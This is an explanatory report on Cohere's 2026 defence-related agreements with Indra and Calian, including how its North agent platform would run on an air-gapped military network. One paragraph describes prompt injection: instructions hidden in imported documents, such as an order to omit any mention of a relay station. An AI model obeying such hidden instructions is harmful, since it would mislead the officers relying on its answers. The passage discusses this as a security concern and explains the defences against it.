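# Cohere's May 2026 agreements with Calian and Indra on sovereign AI for defence

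## The three companies and the announcements of May 2026

In May 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that builds artificial intelligence for businesses and governments, reached two agreements that extend into defence. One was with Indra Group, a Spanish defence and technology company, and the other was with Calian Group, an Ottawa firm that works in military training, space and health care. Indra and Cohere signed a memorandum of understanding, which states what the parties intend to do together and usually doesn't oblige them to buy or deliver anything. Calian and Cohere call theirs a collaboration agreement. The companies published no price, deadline or military buyer for either agreement.

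Indra Group (2026) announced the first agreement, a memorandum with Cohere, from Toronto on 20 May. The two companies signed it while King Felipe VI and Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's first vice-president and minister of economy, trade and business, were leading a business delegation to Canada. Indra presents it as part of the Canadian and Spanish governments' effort to promote bilateral agreements in technology and AI. The memorandum covers defence among other areas, but the announcement gives more space to a planned platform for smaller companies that want to trade abroad.

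Eight days later, on 28 May, Calian (2026) announced an agreement with Cohere in Ottawa, during the week of the city's CANSEC defence exhibition. SpaceQ (2026), a Canadian space news site, reported that Calian also showed ATHORA that week, a software layer meant to connect communications networks, sensors and older military equipment that were not built to work together. Douglas Russell, Cohere's Global Aerospace and Defence Lead, posed with other Cohere staff for a photograph with Calian at the exhibition. Cohere evidently had people assigned to defence by then and did not rely entirely on its partners for contact with the sector.

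Both partners describe Cohere's technology as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or customer keeps control of, though people who use the term disagree about which parts it must control. Indra and Cohere also want to help Spanish and Canadian small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) find business in each other's markets, while Calian wants to let Canadian SMEs try Cohere's tools.

### Cohere

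Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, co-founded the company in 2019. It has headquarters in Toronto and San Francisco and offices in London, New York, Montreal, Paris and Seoul. By May 2026 it had raised about US$1.6 billion. It sells to organisations, and Gomez argued in the Indra announcement that they would rather own their AI than rent it.

Cohere's products are based on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. In training, the model repeatedly predicts how a passage continues, and each error leads to small adjustments in its internal numbers that improve later predictions. The finished model can summarise a long report, translate it or answer questions about it. It can also write fluent but false sentences, which is a more serious problem in a military headquarters than in most offices.

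An LLM on its own only returns text. Agentic AI is an LLM set up to carry out tasks in several steps by searching files and using other software. An LLM alone could not tell an officer which units have finished their winter training, but an agent with access to the right records could look up the units, open their training files, compare the dates and draft a table for the officer to check. North, the product named in the Calian agreement, is Cohere's platform for building and running such agents on an organisation's own data. Indra does not mention North. It uses the term "agentic AI" only for the SME platform, and refers more loosely to "AI-assisted" capabilities for the defence work.

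These customers also care about where the software runs. Most people use LLMs over the internet, on computers owned by the developer or a cloud company. Cohere also offers to install its models on the customer's premises and, according to Gomez, in fully air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. Armed forces often keep classified information on such closed networks. SpaceQ interpreted the Calian agreement as a way to speed up mission planning without exposing classified data to public networks. Calian itself refers to "controlled defence environments", which could mean air-gapped networks or something much less strict.

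### Indra and IndraMind

Indra is by far the larger of Cohere's two partners. It works in defence, space, air traffic management and transport, and sells digital services through its subsidiary Minsait. Its revenue in 2025 was €5.457 billion, and it did business in more than 140 countries. Defence was apparently not yet its largest business, since in July 2026 Euronext carried a Morgan Stanley forecast that Indra's defence revenue could grow to €5.2 billion by 2030, making it the largest part of the group.

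Guasch, Aguado and West Larrañaga reported on 26 May 2026, in *Spanish defence company Indra appoints Renault strategy chief as CEO*, that the Spanish state owned 28% of Indra through the public holding company SEPI, and that Indra stood to gain from a €10.5 billion increase in defence spending that the government had announced the year before. The government also helped to promote the framework behind the memorandum Indra signed, and it controls the budget from which Indra hopes to grow. These ties easily explain a minister's presence on the trip, so it is weak evidence that the Spanish armed forces want Cohere's software.

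Indra plans to carry out the memorandum through IndraMind, its business for AI, cyber defence and the protection of critical assets. When Indra Group launched IndraMind in October 2025, it said the unit had 3,000 staff and a turnover of more than €300 million. A turnover of €300 million would be between 5 and 6 per cent of the group's 2025 revenue. Indra built the unit on more than two decades of work in cybersecurity, electronic warfare, drones and defences against them, large-scale data processing, and command and control.

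In military usage, command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation and direct forces. It includes the staff officers who draft orders, the rules about who may issue them, and the radios and map displays. Among IndraMind's fields, command and control is the closest match for the defence part of the memorandum, because Indra and Cohere propose to use AI there to combine information from many sources and offer commanders options.

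Indra built IndraMind for civil as well as military use. Its stated purpose at launch was to counter hybrid warfare, in which an attacker may strike computer networks, infrastructure and public services at once, blurring the line between civil security and military defence. Indra demonstrated the technology on disaster management, the protection of critical infrastructure and military tasks, and Ignacio Martínez, the unit's director, also spoke of border surveillance. The first joint product with Cohere could therefore be a civil one, for example for an emergency control room.

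The executives who presented IndraMind in 2025 no longer run Indra. Ángel Escribano, then chairman, resigned in the spring of 2026 after allegations of a conflict of interest. He had pushed for Indra to buy Escribano Mechanical & Engineering (EM&E), a weapons manufacturer he owned with his brother Javier. According to Indra Group, his successor, Ángel Simón, was appointed on 2 April. In the week it announced the memorandum with Cohere, Indra also said it would not renew the contract of its chief executive, José Vicente de los Mozos. Jacinto Monge, Indra's head in North America, spoke for the company in the Cohere announcement.

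On 26 May, two days before the Calian announcement, Indra chose Josep Maria Recasens, until then head of strategy at the carmaker Renault, as its new chief executive. His appointment took effect on 17 June, according to Indra Group. EM&E sold its 14.2% stake in Indra in May for €1.388 billion, and by July Spain's stock market regulator was looking into the exit, as EFE's *El Gobierno desvela que la CNMV analiza la salida de los Escribano* (2026) reported.

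At the end of September Indra also dismissed five senior executives from Escribano's time, including the heads of strategy, technology and international business, and put defence and space under one director. Recasens took charge of strategy, technology and products himself until the company could find someone permanent. Libre Mercado's *Indra ajusta cuentas y prescinde de la cúpula directiva* (2026) lists the new divisions without mentioning IndraMind, so it is unclear where the unit now sits or who it reports to. The turnover matters more because Indra signed a memorandum rather than a purchase contract. A memorandum depends mostly on intentions, and most of the people at Indra who might have held them have left.

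There is better evidence that IndraMind itself is safe. Economía Digital's *Indra a examen* (2026) reported that Simón and Recasens were still in charge on 25 November, when they presented Indra's long-delayed strategic plan. The plan aims for revenue of €12 billion in 2030, more than double the 2025 figure. El Español's *El 'milagro de Recasens' en Indra* (2026) describes IndraMind as the keystone of the group's development in defence. The new management has thus kept the unit that is supposed to work with Cohere and given it a central role. This makes the memorandum more likely to survive, but it does not show how much of IndraMind's AI will come from Cohere.

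### Calian and Calian VENTURES

Calian has been in business for over 40 years and had more than 6,000 people in May 2026. Its customers are in defence, space, health care and other critical infrastructure. Its work in military training and operational readiness is the part relevant to the agreement with Cohere. Chris Pogue, who heads Calian's defence and space business, spoke for the company in the announcement. Chad Watson, director of strategy and growth for learning, stood beside him in the CANSEC photograph, which is a small hint that the partners may begin with training and move to operations later.

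Two correct revenue figures for Calian are in circulation. In its results of 30 November, Calian (2026) reported C$788 million for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, up 14 per cent. That figure excludes the US commercial IT business that Calian sold on the last day of that fiscal year. With that business included, revenue was C$902 million, up 17 per cent. The buyer was Trace3, according to The Canadian Press' *Calian Group reports $33.5M Q4 profit* (2026). The lower figure better describes the company that Cohere now has as a partner. The headcount of 6,000 dates from before the sale.

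At the end of September, Calian had a backlog of C$1.7 billion in work ordered but not yet done. About 70 per cent of that, or C$1.2 billion, was for defence. A year earlier, The Canadian Press (2025) reported a total backlog of C$1.4 billion. At the 2026 rate of revenue, the present backlog would last about two years.

The sale was part of Calian's shift towards the military market. In August the company had bought Galaxy Broadband, a satellite communications provider, and Boucher (2026) concluded in *Calian Q4 2026 results* that the two deals leave Calian focused on defence and space. Adjusted operating profit nevertheless fell 26 per cent in the fourth quarter, and Calian's shares lost 9.1 per cent on the day it published the results. Calian has plenty of defence work as it enters the Cohere agreement, but its profit is lower than investors had hoped.

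Calian works with smaller firms through Calian VENTURES, which SpaceQ calls its innovation arm. The Ottawa Business Journal listed the launch of VENTURES among the highlights of the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and said its purpose was to support the growth of Canadian defence SMEs and partners. SpaceQ also sees a commercial plan behind it. Small Canadian technology companies would reach the military through Calian, using ATHORA to connect their products and Cohere's models to add AI, and Calian would become the integrator for large defence projects. Shortly before CANSEC, Calian's chief executive, Patrick Houston, told investors that the company needed to invest now to win a share of the growing demand.

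Under the agreement with Cohere, VENTURES would let Canadian SMEs and partners use and evaluate the AI. Calian has not said how many firms it expects to take part or whether they would have to pay.

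## What the two agreements commit the companies to

Cohere and its partners have not published the agreements. Outsiders know them only through press releases, which companies write to interest customers and investors. A release can make a vague plan sound like a promise or leave out duties the parties accepted. The published wording still narrows down what the companies could have promised.

### When a signed document is binding

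If one party to a binding contract fails to do what it promised, the other can ask a court for compensation or, in some cases, an order to perform. In Ontario, where Cohere and Calian both have headquarters, courts ask whether the parties meant to be legally bound and whether they settled the essential terms. In *Bawitko Investments v. Kernels Popcorn* (1991), the Ontario Court of Appeal set out the rule that parties have no enforceable contract yet if they leave essential terms open or mean to be bound only once they sign a formal contract.

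Spanish law is much the same. Article 1261 of the Civil Code requires consent, a definite object and a "cause", meaning the legal reason for the obligation, such as the price a seller receives for goods. Under Article 1273, the quantity may stay open as long as the parties can work it out without a new agreement. A promise by Indra to buy one Cohere licence for every IndraMind employee could therefore be binding, but a promise to buy "a suitable number, to be agreed" could not, because the parties would still have to agree on the number.

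In either country, a document's title does not settle whether it is binding. A memorandum of understanding can be binding if its terms are definite and the signatories meant it to be, while a collaboration agreement may contain only plans. But people usually choose the word "memorandum" to signal that they are not yet making a contract, and governments often state this explicitly. The UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*, a memorandum on sharing computing power for AI, ends with a statement that it creates no financial obligations and is not legally binding. In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), the two departments call themselves "participants" who have reached an "understanding", avoiding the usual contract terms "parties" and "agree".

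Canada and Spain signed a legally binding framework for exchanging classified information, to replace a non-binding interim arrangement, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Spain sign General Security of Information Agreement* (2025). The framework covers defence intelligence and technical data on weapons, and it had not yet entered into force when the two countries announced it in September 2025. It may one day matter to Indra and Cohere, since a joint military product would probably need information from both countries, but it does not oblige anyone to build or buy one.

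Memoranda between companies often combine a non-binding business plan with binding clauses on confidentiality, costs and governing law. The Indra memorandum may well contain such binding clauses, but nobody outside the companies can know which. An exclusivity clause would matter most. If Indra had agreed to use only Cohere's language models for certain work, the memorandum would keep rivals out even if Indra never bought anything. That seems unlikely given Cohere's deals with other defence suppliers. Hemmadi (2026), in *Calian to work with Cohere on AI tools for defence*, a briefing for the Canadian news site The Logic, listed similar Cohere deals with Saab on planes and with Thales, Hanwha and TKMS on ships. Hanwha and TKMS are rival shipbuilders, so Cohere evidently doesn't tie itself to one supplier in a market. It is also unknown who would own jointly developed software and whether either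 side can withdraw without notice.

Calian and Cohere call their deal a "collaboration agreement", a term with no fixed legal meaning. It usually describes a division of work between companies that otherwise stay separate. Such agreements are binding more often than memoranda are, so the name is slight evidence that the two companies have obligations to each other. Those obligations could be as small as providing some software licences and staff time for a trial.

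Armed forces often buy services in two steps. They first sign a contract that fixes prices and conditions, then issue task orders under it. Each task order instructs the supplier to do specified work and entitles it to payment. Neither Indra nor Calian mentioned such a contract in its announcement, so as far as is publicly known, no armed force can order anything under either agreement.

### The Indra memorandum

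Indra Group's announcement is firmest about what each company would contribute. Cohere "will provide" large language models, while IndraMind will contribute computing and data management, and secure access to the infrastructure on which the models run. Indra uses softer verbs for most of the rest, such as "envisages" and "is planned". The geographical scope covers Spain, Canada and the rest of Europe. The two companies also want to involve leading Spanish and Canadian firms, which Indra does not name.

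Even "will provide" is hard to enforce without more detail. One of the plans is to develop AI capabilities adapted to Castilian Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. If Cohere had delivered nothing in Basque by 2028 and Indra sued, the judge would need to know which model Cohere owed, by what date, how good its Basque had to be, and what Indra was to pay. The announcement gives none of these terms. Indra might win if the unpublished text includes them, but would have little to claim if that text is as general as the announcement.

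The trade platform for smaller companies would collect business intelligence and build growth scenarios, each with a likelihood of success and possible plans of action. A Galician firm that makes parts for fishing boats, for instance, might use it to decide whether to try Nova Scotia or British Columbia first. A digital assistant acting for the firm would then look for opportunities, filter potential partners and prepare the next steps. The firm could also add other agents from a marketplace as needed, for example to deal with trade matters. People would still negotiate and make the final decision.

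Before the Galician firm contacted a Canadian distributor, a "verification layer" would check essential facts about the distributor, such as whether it is properly registered. Indra wants public bodies and institutional sources to support these checks. They are a sensible precaution, since an LLM can produce a convincing description of a company that doesn't exist. But Indra and Cohere can't build the platform as described unless public bodies supply the records, and Indra names none that has agreed to. Indra also doesn't explain how the platform would calculate a likelihood of success, which is probably the hardest part to get right.

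Two short paragraphs at the end cover defence. The companies want to improve analysis, mission planning and interoperability (the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together) during multinational exercises and operations. The work also includes AI-assisted command and control.

Indra describes the defence work as "research into cases of artificial intelligence in defence" in its opening summary, but later as "developing and implementing solutions". Two companies can do research by themselves and finish with a report. To implement something in a multinational exercise, they need a working system, permission to connect it, and at least one armed force that wants to use it. The difference in wording may come from translation, since "research into cases" reads like a clumsy rendering of a Spanish phrase about use cases. Until a military user appears, it is safer to read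 the agreement as a commitment only to research.

Cohere's much shorter account, *Announcing strategic MOUs with Indra Group and Multiverse Computing* (2026), uses the stronger phrase. However, it leaves out command and control and describes the trade platform as one for "enterprises", without singling out small firms. The companies also differ on what will go into IndraMind's systems. Indra means the new language capabilities, whereas Cohere writes of "Cohere's integration", which could cover anything it makes. These differences are small, and a short blog post has to leave things out, but they are a reason not to read much into a single word in either text.

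### The Canada–Spain memorandum and Multiverse

On 20 May, the day of Indra's announcement, the Canadian and Spanish governments signed their own memorandum, a framework for AI cooperation, at the MaRS Discovery District, an innovation centre in Toronto. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, and Carlos Cuerpo signed it with King Felipe present.

The memorandum followed from a wider effort on trade. In Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement* (2025), published in December, ministers from the two countries, including Cuerpo, set a goal of doubling trade over the coming years. They also welcomed the results of a business forum on innovation, AI and essential infrastructure, held in Toronto on 3 December.

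According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon, His Majesty King Felipe VI of Spain and Spanish Deputy* (2026), cooperation "may include" access to computing power, the adoption of AI, and closer connections between government, industry and others. The memorandum also supports the safe and responsible use of AI. The Canadian government's account doesn't mention a budget, projects, defence, Indra or Cohere. Indra can point to the memorandum as political encouragement for working with a Canadian AI company, but the defence work appears to be the companies' own addition.

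At the time of the visit, Cohere signed another memorandum with the Canadian entity of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that uses quantum-inspired methods to make AI models more efficient. The two will "explore and pursue" commercial opportunities in Europe and Canada, including projects that the governments' Canada–Spain framework may support, possibly with funding. Cohere names no such project and no sum. It says the purpose is for each company to raise its revenue in the other's home market, and it doesn't mention military work.

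Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere eyes Spanish team-ups as Ottawa and Madrid vow AI collaboration*, called the Multiverse agreement "non-binding", along with one that the Montreal software company Coveo signed with Multiverse. He did not use the word for the Indra memorandum, and wrote only that Cohere "plans to work with" Indra. The Indra and Multiverse documents probably have similar force, because Cohere announced them together under the same name, so his omission is not good evidence that the Indra memorandum is binding.

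Cohere also normally signs a memorandum first. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025), the federal government signed one with the company in August 2025. It was meant "to explore opportunities" for using AI across the public service and to build up Canada's ability to use and export AI commercially.

### The Calian agreement

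Calian's announcement is shorter than Indra's and almost entirely about defence. The companies "will evaluate and integrate" sovereign AI in defence environments. A company can evaluate software without integrating it into existing systems and routines, and would normally integrate it only if the evaluation went well. Calian gives no criteria for moving from evaluation to integration.

The detailed commitments are mostly to evaluate the technology. Calian and Cohere will apply North in "controlled defence environments" to explore how AI can produce faster and better insights for operations and training. They will assess its effect on mission planning, decision support, training effectiveness and operational workflows. Operational workflows could mean almost any routine staff work, from compiling a daily report to ordering spare parts. Small firms that join through Calian VENTURES will also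 "access and evaluate" the technology.

Calian wrote that the partners will assess "how AI enhances" these activities, while a neutral evaluator would ask whether it does. The phrase may mean nothing, since press releases usually use optimistic wording, but both companies would gain from a good result, and the announcement doesn't mention an outside evaluator.

Dave Ferris, who leads Cohere's public-sector business, made the strongest statement, saying in the announcement that the partners would "move beyond evaluation into real-world use" and work through problems of data sensitivity, scale and adoption. This is the best evidence that Cohere sees the trial as a step towards a sale. It is still one executive's statement of purpose, and real-world use depends on customers. Calian lists the Canadian military, allied forces and smaller companies as beneficiaries, but none of them is a party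 to the agreement.

Suppose Cohere and Calian install North on a few computers at a Calian training centre, let instructors try it for a month, and stop because the results are poor. They would have evaluated the software in what might count as a controlled defence environment. Neither could easily accuse the other of breaking the promises Calian has published, even though no soldier had used the product.

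Calian ends the release by warning that forward-looking statements may not come true and that it has no obligation to update them. Investors therefore can't count on Calian to tell them if the trial ends. Readers can learn little about Cohere from the warning, because Calian attaches the same one to its financial results.

The table compares what the companies have announced.

| | Indra memorandum, 20 May | Calian agreement, 28 May |
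|---|---|---|
| **Cohere supplies** | Large language models | North and generative AI |
| **The partner supplies** | Computing, data management and access to infrastructure, through IndraMind | Expertise in military training and operational readiness |
| **For whom** | SMEs in both countries; multinational forces, none named | Canadian and allied forces, none named; Canadian SMEs and partners |
| **Defence uses** | Analysis, mission planning, interoperability, command and control | Mission planning, decision support, training, operational workflows |
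| **Civil uses** | Trade platform with company checks and a marketplace of agents | Access for SMEs through VENTURES, which may also serve defence |
| **Other plans** | AI capabilities for Spain's official languages | None |
| **Missing** | Price, dates, military buyer, measure of success | Price, dates, military buyer, measure of success |

### How press reports went further

Several journalists described the agreements in firmer terms than the companies had. Hemmadi wrote that Calian "will add" North to its military operations and training systems. He had some basis for this, since Calian used the word "integrate", but Calian was referring to AI in defence environments and did not name its own systems. Hemmadi also wrote that Calian's venture arm would help small defence firms adopt Cohere's AI, whereas Calian had offered them a chance to try it.

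Calian's announcement doesn't mention classified information, and Ferris speaks only of working through "data sensitivity". SpaceQ, however, changed "evaluate and integrate" to "evaluate and deploy", and reported that the partners would use North to process sensitive data while keeping classified data off public networks. That may well be the long-term goal, but the companies could begin with invented exercise material, which would be quicker to arrange and would do less damage if it leaked.

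Calian and Cohere would need a binding contract to handle an ally's classified information under rules like those in a treaty between Canada and its treaty partner. The treaty defines a "classified contract" as a legally binding instrument that requires a contractor to access such information (Government of Canada, 2026). The May announcement is not evidence that the companies have such a contract.

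The Indra memorandum seemed more significant for a different reason, because it was reported together with the governments' agreement. *Spain and Canada sign an alliance in defense and AI* (2026), published in the Catalan newspaper Ara, treats the bilateral memorandum and that day's business deals as one strategic alliance. A reader could easily conclude that the two states had agreed to develop military AI. According to the Canadian government, they agreed to cooperate on AI in general, and Indra and Cohere brought in defence.

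### What Calian has told investors since

A listed company has good reason to tell its shareholders about new business, so Calian's later reports give some idea of how important the Cohere agreement is to the company. The agreement fell in the quarter that ended on 30 June 2026. In its results for that quarter, published on 13 August, Calian (2026) reported C$168 million in new contracts and did not mention Cohere, though it did describe its planned purchase of Galaxy Broadband and a British Army training agreement announced only two days earlier.

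The British Army agreement is an example of a firm commitment, with its customer, price, start date and duration all public. Calian's British subsidiary will work for Raytheon UK, which leads the consortium Omnia Training, from October 2026. Calian expects about C$296 million (£159 million) in contracted base revenue over 15 years, or nearly C$20 million a year. Houston, Calian's chief executive, confirmed to an analyst that a variable component could effectively double the base value over the term, as SpaceQ reported in August.

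Calian signed another contract of this type in the autumn. Halldale's *NATO Awards CAD$47M Contract for Exercise Scenarios* (2026) describes an order to develop training scenarios for NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The contract runs for five years and the centre is in Stavanger, Norway, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Calian $47M NATO contract* (2026). The contract is worth a little over C$9 million a year. Writing scenarios involves a lot of text, so Calian could try out an LLM on this sort of job without involving a real operation.

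Calian is also fairly willing to announce partnerships without giving a price. In September it agreed with SkyFall, a Ukrainian technology and defence company, to develop drone training for armed forces in Canada, the United Kingdom and other allied countries. Financial terms were not immediately available, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Calian partners with Ukrainian tech and defence company SkyFall for drone training* (2026). The Cohere agreement looks much more like this partnership than the contracts with Raytheon UK and NATO.

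Calian mentioned AI to investors in August. Quartr's *Calian Group (CGY) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), which condenses the company's analyst call and slides, lists "AI partnerships" among Calian's investments in innovation, alongside ATHORA and a consortium for Arctic maritime security. The summary does not name Cohere, though Cohere is presumably one of the partners. At that point, Calian was presenting AI as an investment it hoped would bring in business later.

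By 30 November there was still no sign of a sale. Calian reported C$1.112 billion in new contracts for the full year, including C$452 million in the last quarter. The British Army agreement probably accounts for about two thirds of that quarter's figure. Cohere does not appear in Calian's highlights for the year or the quarter, which include the appointment of two executives.

This silence is limited evidence. Backlog and new contract signings measure work that customers have ordered, so an agreement without a price adds nothing to either. The figures would be the same whether a trial of North was going well or had never started. Calian might also have to keep a military trial confidential. But Houston has been trying to convince shareholders that spending on new technology will pay off, and announcing a first military customer for North would have helped him. Calian had most likely not won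 a large order for Cohere's technology by the end of November.

Indra's accounts would be a poorer test because the company is much bigger. A contract with Cohere worth €20 million a year would be less than half a per cent of Indra's 2025 revenue. It could be too small for Indra to mention in its results, even if it was important to Cohere and to the officers who used the software.

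## How Cohere's system would run on a closed military network

Calian wants to try North in "controlled defence environments", and Indra plans to run Cohere's models on IndraMind's computers. Neither company has published a design, but Cohere has described its software in some detail and outsiders have tested its main model. That is enough to work out roughly what a military customer would install and what the software could do.

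### One request, from question to answer

Suppose Calian installs North at an army training centre, on a network with no link to the internet. The centre's servers hold thousands of exercise plans, daily logs and reports that units wrote afterwards. A training officer wants to know what went wrong with radios in past winter exercises and how the units dealt with it. This example is invented, and a real installation could differ in many details.

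North first has to establish who the officer is and which files they may open. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, lists access controls and permissions among North's features. The check has to come before the search, because if a restricted report reached the LLM, parts of it could appear in the answer even if the instructions said to leave it out. A military network also needs finer rules than most office networks. Some reports may be open to Canadians but closed to visiting allies, and ordinary folder permissions may not record that.

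North then uses Compass, Cohere's search tool, to find relevant passages (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Compass relies on two smaller models. The first, Embed, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Compass compares the embedding of the officer's question with those of the stored passages and picks out the closest. A keyword search for "radio failure" would miss a log entry about sets that "went dead below minus thirty", but the two phrases should have similar embeddings. The second model, Rerank, then scores the selected passages against the question and puts the most relevant first.

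North passes the best passages and the question to the language model, which writes an answer from them. Generating an answer from retrieved text in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Written Testimony of Dave Ferris*, Ferris (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that Patrick Lewis, then Cohere's director of machine learning, had invented the method.

The training centre would need RAG for two reasons. Cohere's main model, Command A+, was trained on text that ends in April 2025, according to Cohere, and that text presumably included no classified exercise logs. The model can also process only 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or about 190 pages. The centre's archive would be far longer, so the answer depends heavily on which pages the search finds.

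If the officer also asks how many radio faults each unit reported, North may have to query a maintenance database. It can connect to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside software. *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* (Riley, 2026) lists ready-made connections to the office and programming tools Slack, GitHub, SharePoint and OneDrive. Someone would have to write the connection to an army's own maintenance records, and Calian is the obvious candidate because it knows the training systems and Cohere probably doesn't.

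Some steps can wait for a person's approval. BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North* describes a pop-up window that requests the user's input before North sends an email. North 2, which Cohere released in October 2026, also brings in a person for steps that need sign-off. The training centre might let the agent search and count freely but require an officer's approval before the agent sends a summary to other units.

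The officer then gets an answer with references to the passages behind it, and can open the logs to check. References make mistakes easier to catch, but they don't help when the search misses a report. If the results leave out the only account of a failed satellite link, every sentence in the answer may be correct and the answer will still mislead the officer. A reference can also lead to a real passage that doesn't support the claim next to it.

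The documents the system processes may contain prompt injection attacks, which are instructions to the AI hidden in the text, such as an order to leave out any mention of a certain relay station. An air gap keeps most outsiders away, but armies import files from allies and contractors, and intelligence staff import them from the enemy. According to Riley, North 2 can screen for attempted prompt injection and for personal information in questions and answers. Such filters miss some attacks, so the centre would still have to control which files come in.

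North 2 also gives each agent a memory that lasts between sessions, and lets staff share agents across an organisation. These features save work in an office, but on a military network they could leak information if they aren't set up carefully. For example, an agent that helped a colonel with a restricted plan must not retain any of it when a contractor later uses the same agent.

### Public cloud, private cloud and the customer's own servers

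Cohere's *North 2* lets the customer choose between cloud, on-premises and air-gapped installation. That choice determines who can access the data and who has to keep the system working. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though contracts can differ.

| Where the software runs | Who holds the data | Who installs updates | What fails without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public cloud** | The provider, on computers that many customers share | The provider | Everything |
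| **Private cloud** | The provider, on computers or a section reserved for one customer | The provider, sometimes with the customer's consent | Everything, unless the customer has its own line to the data centre |
| **Customer's own servers** | The customer | The customer, usually by download | Web searches, outside software and downloads |
| **Air-gapped servers** | The customer | The customer, who has to carry the files in | Nothing, since the system never relied on a connection |

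Cohere says it can't see a customer's data when North runs on the customer's premises, BetaKit reported. Ordinary on-premises customers have to trust Cohere on this or monitor the traffic leaving their networks, but an air-gapped customer has much less to worry about because the data has no route back to Cohere.

In exchange, the customer has to do its own maintenance. Staff must bring each update across the air gap, check it for malicious code and perhaps get it approved. Ferris told the senators that the Pentagon's approval process for new software sometimes took 12 to 18 months. If a Canadian base submitted Command A+ in December 2026 and waited as long, the model's knowledge would be 32 to 38 months old on its first day of use. RAG would partly make up for this by supplying recent documents. But the model would have no background knowledge of a drone that entered service in 2026, and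 could misunderstand a log that mentioned it only by name.

Security fixes would also arrive late. In November 2026 Cohere completed its purchase of AISLE, a company whose software finds and fixes vulnerabilities in other software. AISLE's work could make North safer, but an air-gapped customer would benefit only after someone physically brought the fixed version to its network.

Slow updates do have one advantage. On a closed network, the army decides when the model changes, so it can keep using the version it tested. A cloud provider can replace a model overnight, and prompts that worked well with the old model may work badly with the new one.

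Calian could most easily start its trial in a private cloud with unclassified training material, but it would then learn little about how well North works on an air-gapped network.

### How much memory the model needs

An army can't temporarily rent extra computers for a network with no outside connection, so it has to buy enough hardware in advance. How much it needs depends largely on the size of the model. LLMs usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should all fit in the GPUs' own memory, because fetching them from elsewhere makes the model much slower.

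In March 2025 Cohere said Command A, its main model at the time, needed only two GPUs. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Command A*, quoted the company's comparison with other models that needed as many as 32. Cohere was referring to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which commonly have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each.

Command A has 111 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take 222 GB of memory, which is too much for two GPUs with 160 GB between them. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they take 111 GB, which fits and leaves 49 GB free.

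The system needs that remaining memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token while it works on a request. These add up when documents are long or many people use the system at once. If each request took 5 GB, a figure chosen only for illustration, nine officers could use Command A at the same time and a tenth would have to wait. At 4 bits, the parameters would take about 56 GB, so the model would fit on one GPU. Two GPUs would then have room for perhaps twenty officers at once.

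Engineers call this reduction in bits quantization. Like rounding prices to the nearest dollar, it makes each number slightly wrong, which may or may not throw off the total. Command A+, the successor that Cohere released in May 2026, relies on quantization more heavily. It has 218 billion parameters, so even the 8-bit version is too large for two H100s. Cohere says the 4-bit version needs at least two H100s or one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

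The table applies the same formula to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is an open-weight model, meaning the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put Kimi K3's size at 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Command A** | 111 billion | 222 GB | 111 GB | 56 GB |
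| **Command A+** | 218 billion | 436 GB | 218 GB | 109 GB |
| **Kimi K3** | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Even with its weights stored at 4 bits each, Kimi K3 would need at least 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory apiece just to load. A ministry's data centre could house them, but a brigade headquarters that moves every few days probably couldn't. Two GPUs, by contrast, fit in a single server.

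The figure of 109 GB for Command A+ is slightly too low because, according to VentureBeat, Cohere compresses only part of the model to 4 bits and leaves the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, at full precision. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) calls the resulting differences in quality "imperceptible". A customer could test this by running the same few hundred questions on the 16-bit and 4-bit versions on a larger computer before buying the smaller one.

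Command A+ is also faster than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many specialised parts for each token, so about 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters are active at a time. The rest must still be in memory because they may be used for the next token. Cohere measured up to 63% more output per second than from Command A Reasoning, an older model half the size that uses every parameter for every token.

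For vehicles and other places with little power, Ferris recommended much smaller models of around 7 billion parameters, carefully tuned for one task. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes 3.5 GB, which a good laptop can hold. It might sort incoming messages by topic well enough, but it would be poor at comparing ten years of exercise reports.

### How good Cohere's models are

By Cohere's own measurements, Command A+ performs much better than the company's earlier model, Command A Reasoning. It scored 85% against 37% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, which tests whether an agent can resolve telephone customers' problems, and 25% against 3% on a set of hard command-line tasks.

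Cohere also tested the two models inside North, which is closer to what Calian would use. Accuracy in answering questions from connected files rose by 20%, and the quality of spreadsheet analysis rose by 32%. Cohere gives no starting level for either, so these figures don't show how often North gets an answer right. The score for using what an agent had stored in earlier sessions rose from 39% to 54%, which still leaves many failures. Cohere used language models to mark all three tests, and the questions came from business, so military tasks would need separate tests.

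Command A+ does less well in outside tests. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) gave it 37 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put the best open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, at 54 on the same index and the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 60. The Decoder noted that Command A+ was roughly level with Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model with a seventh as many parameters.

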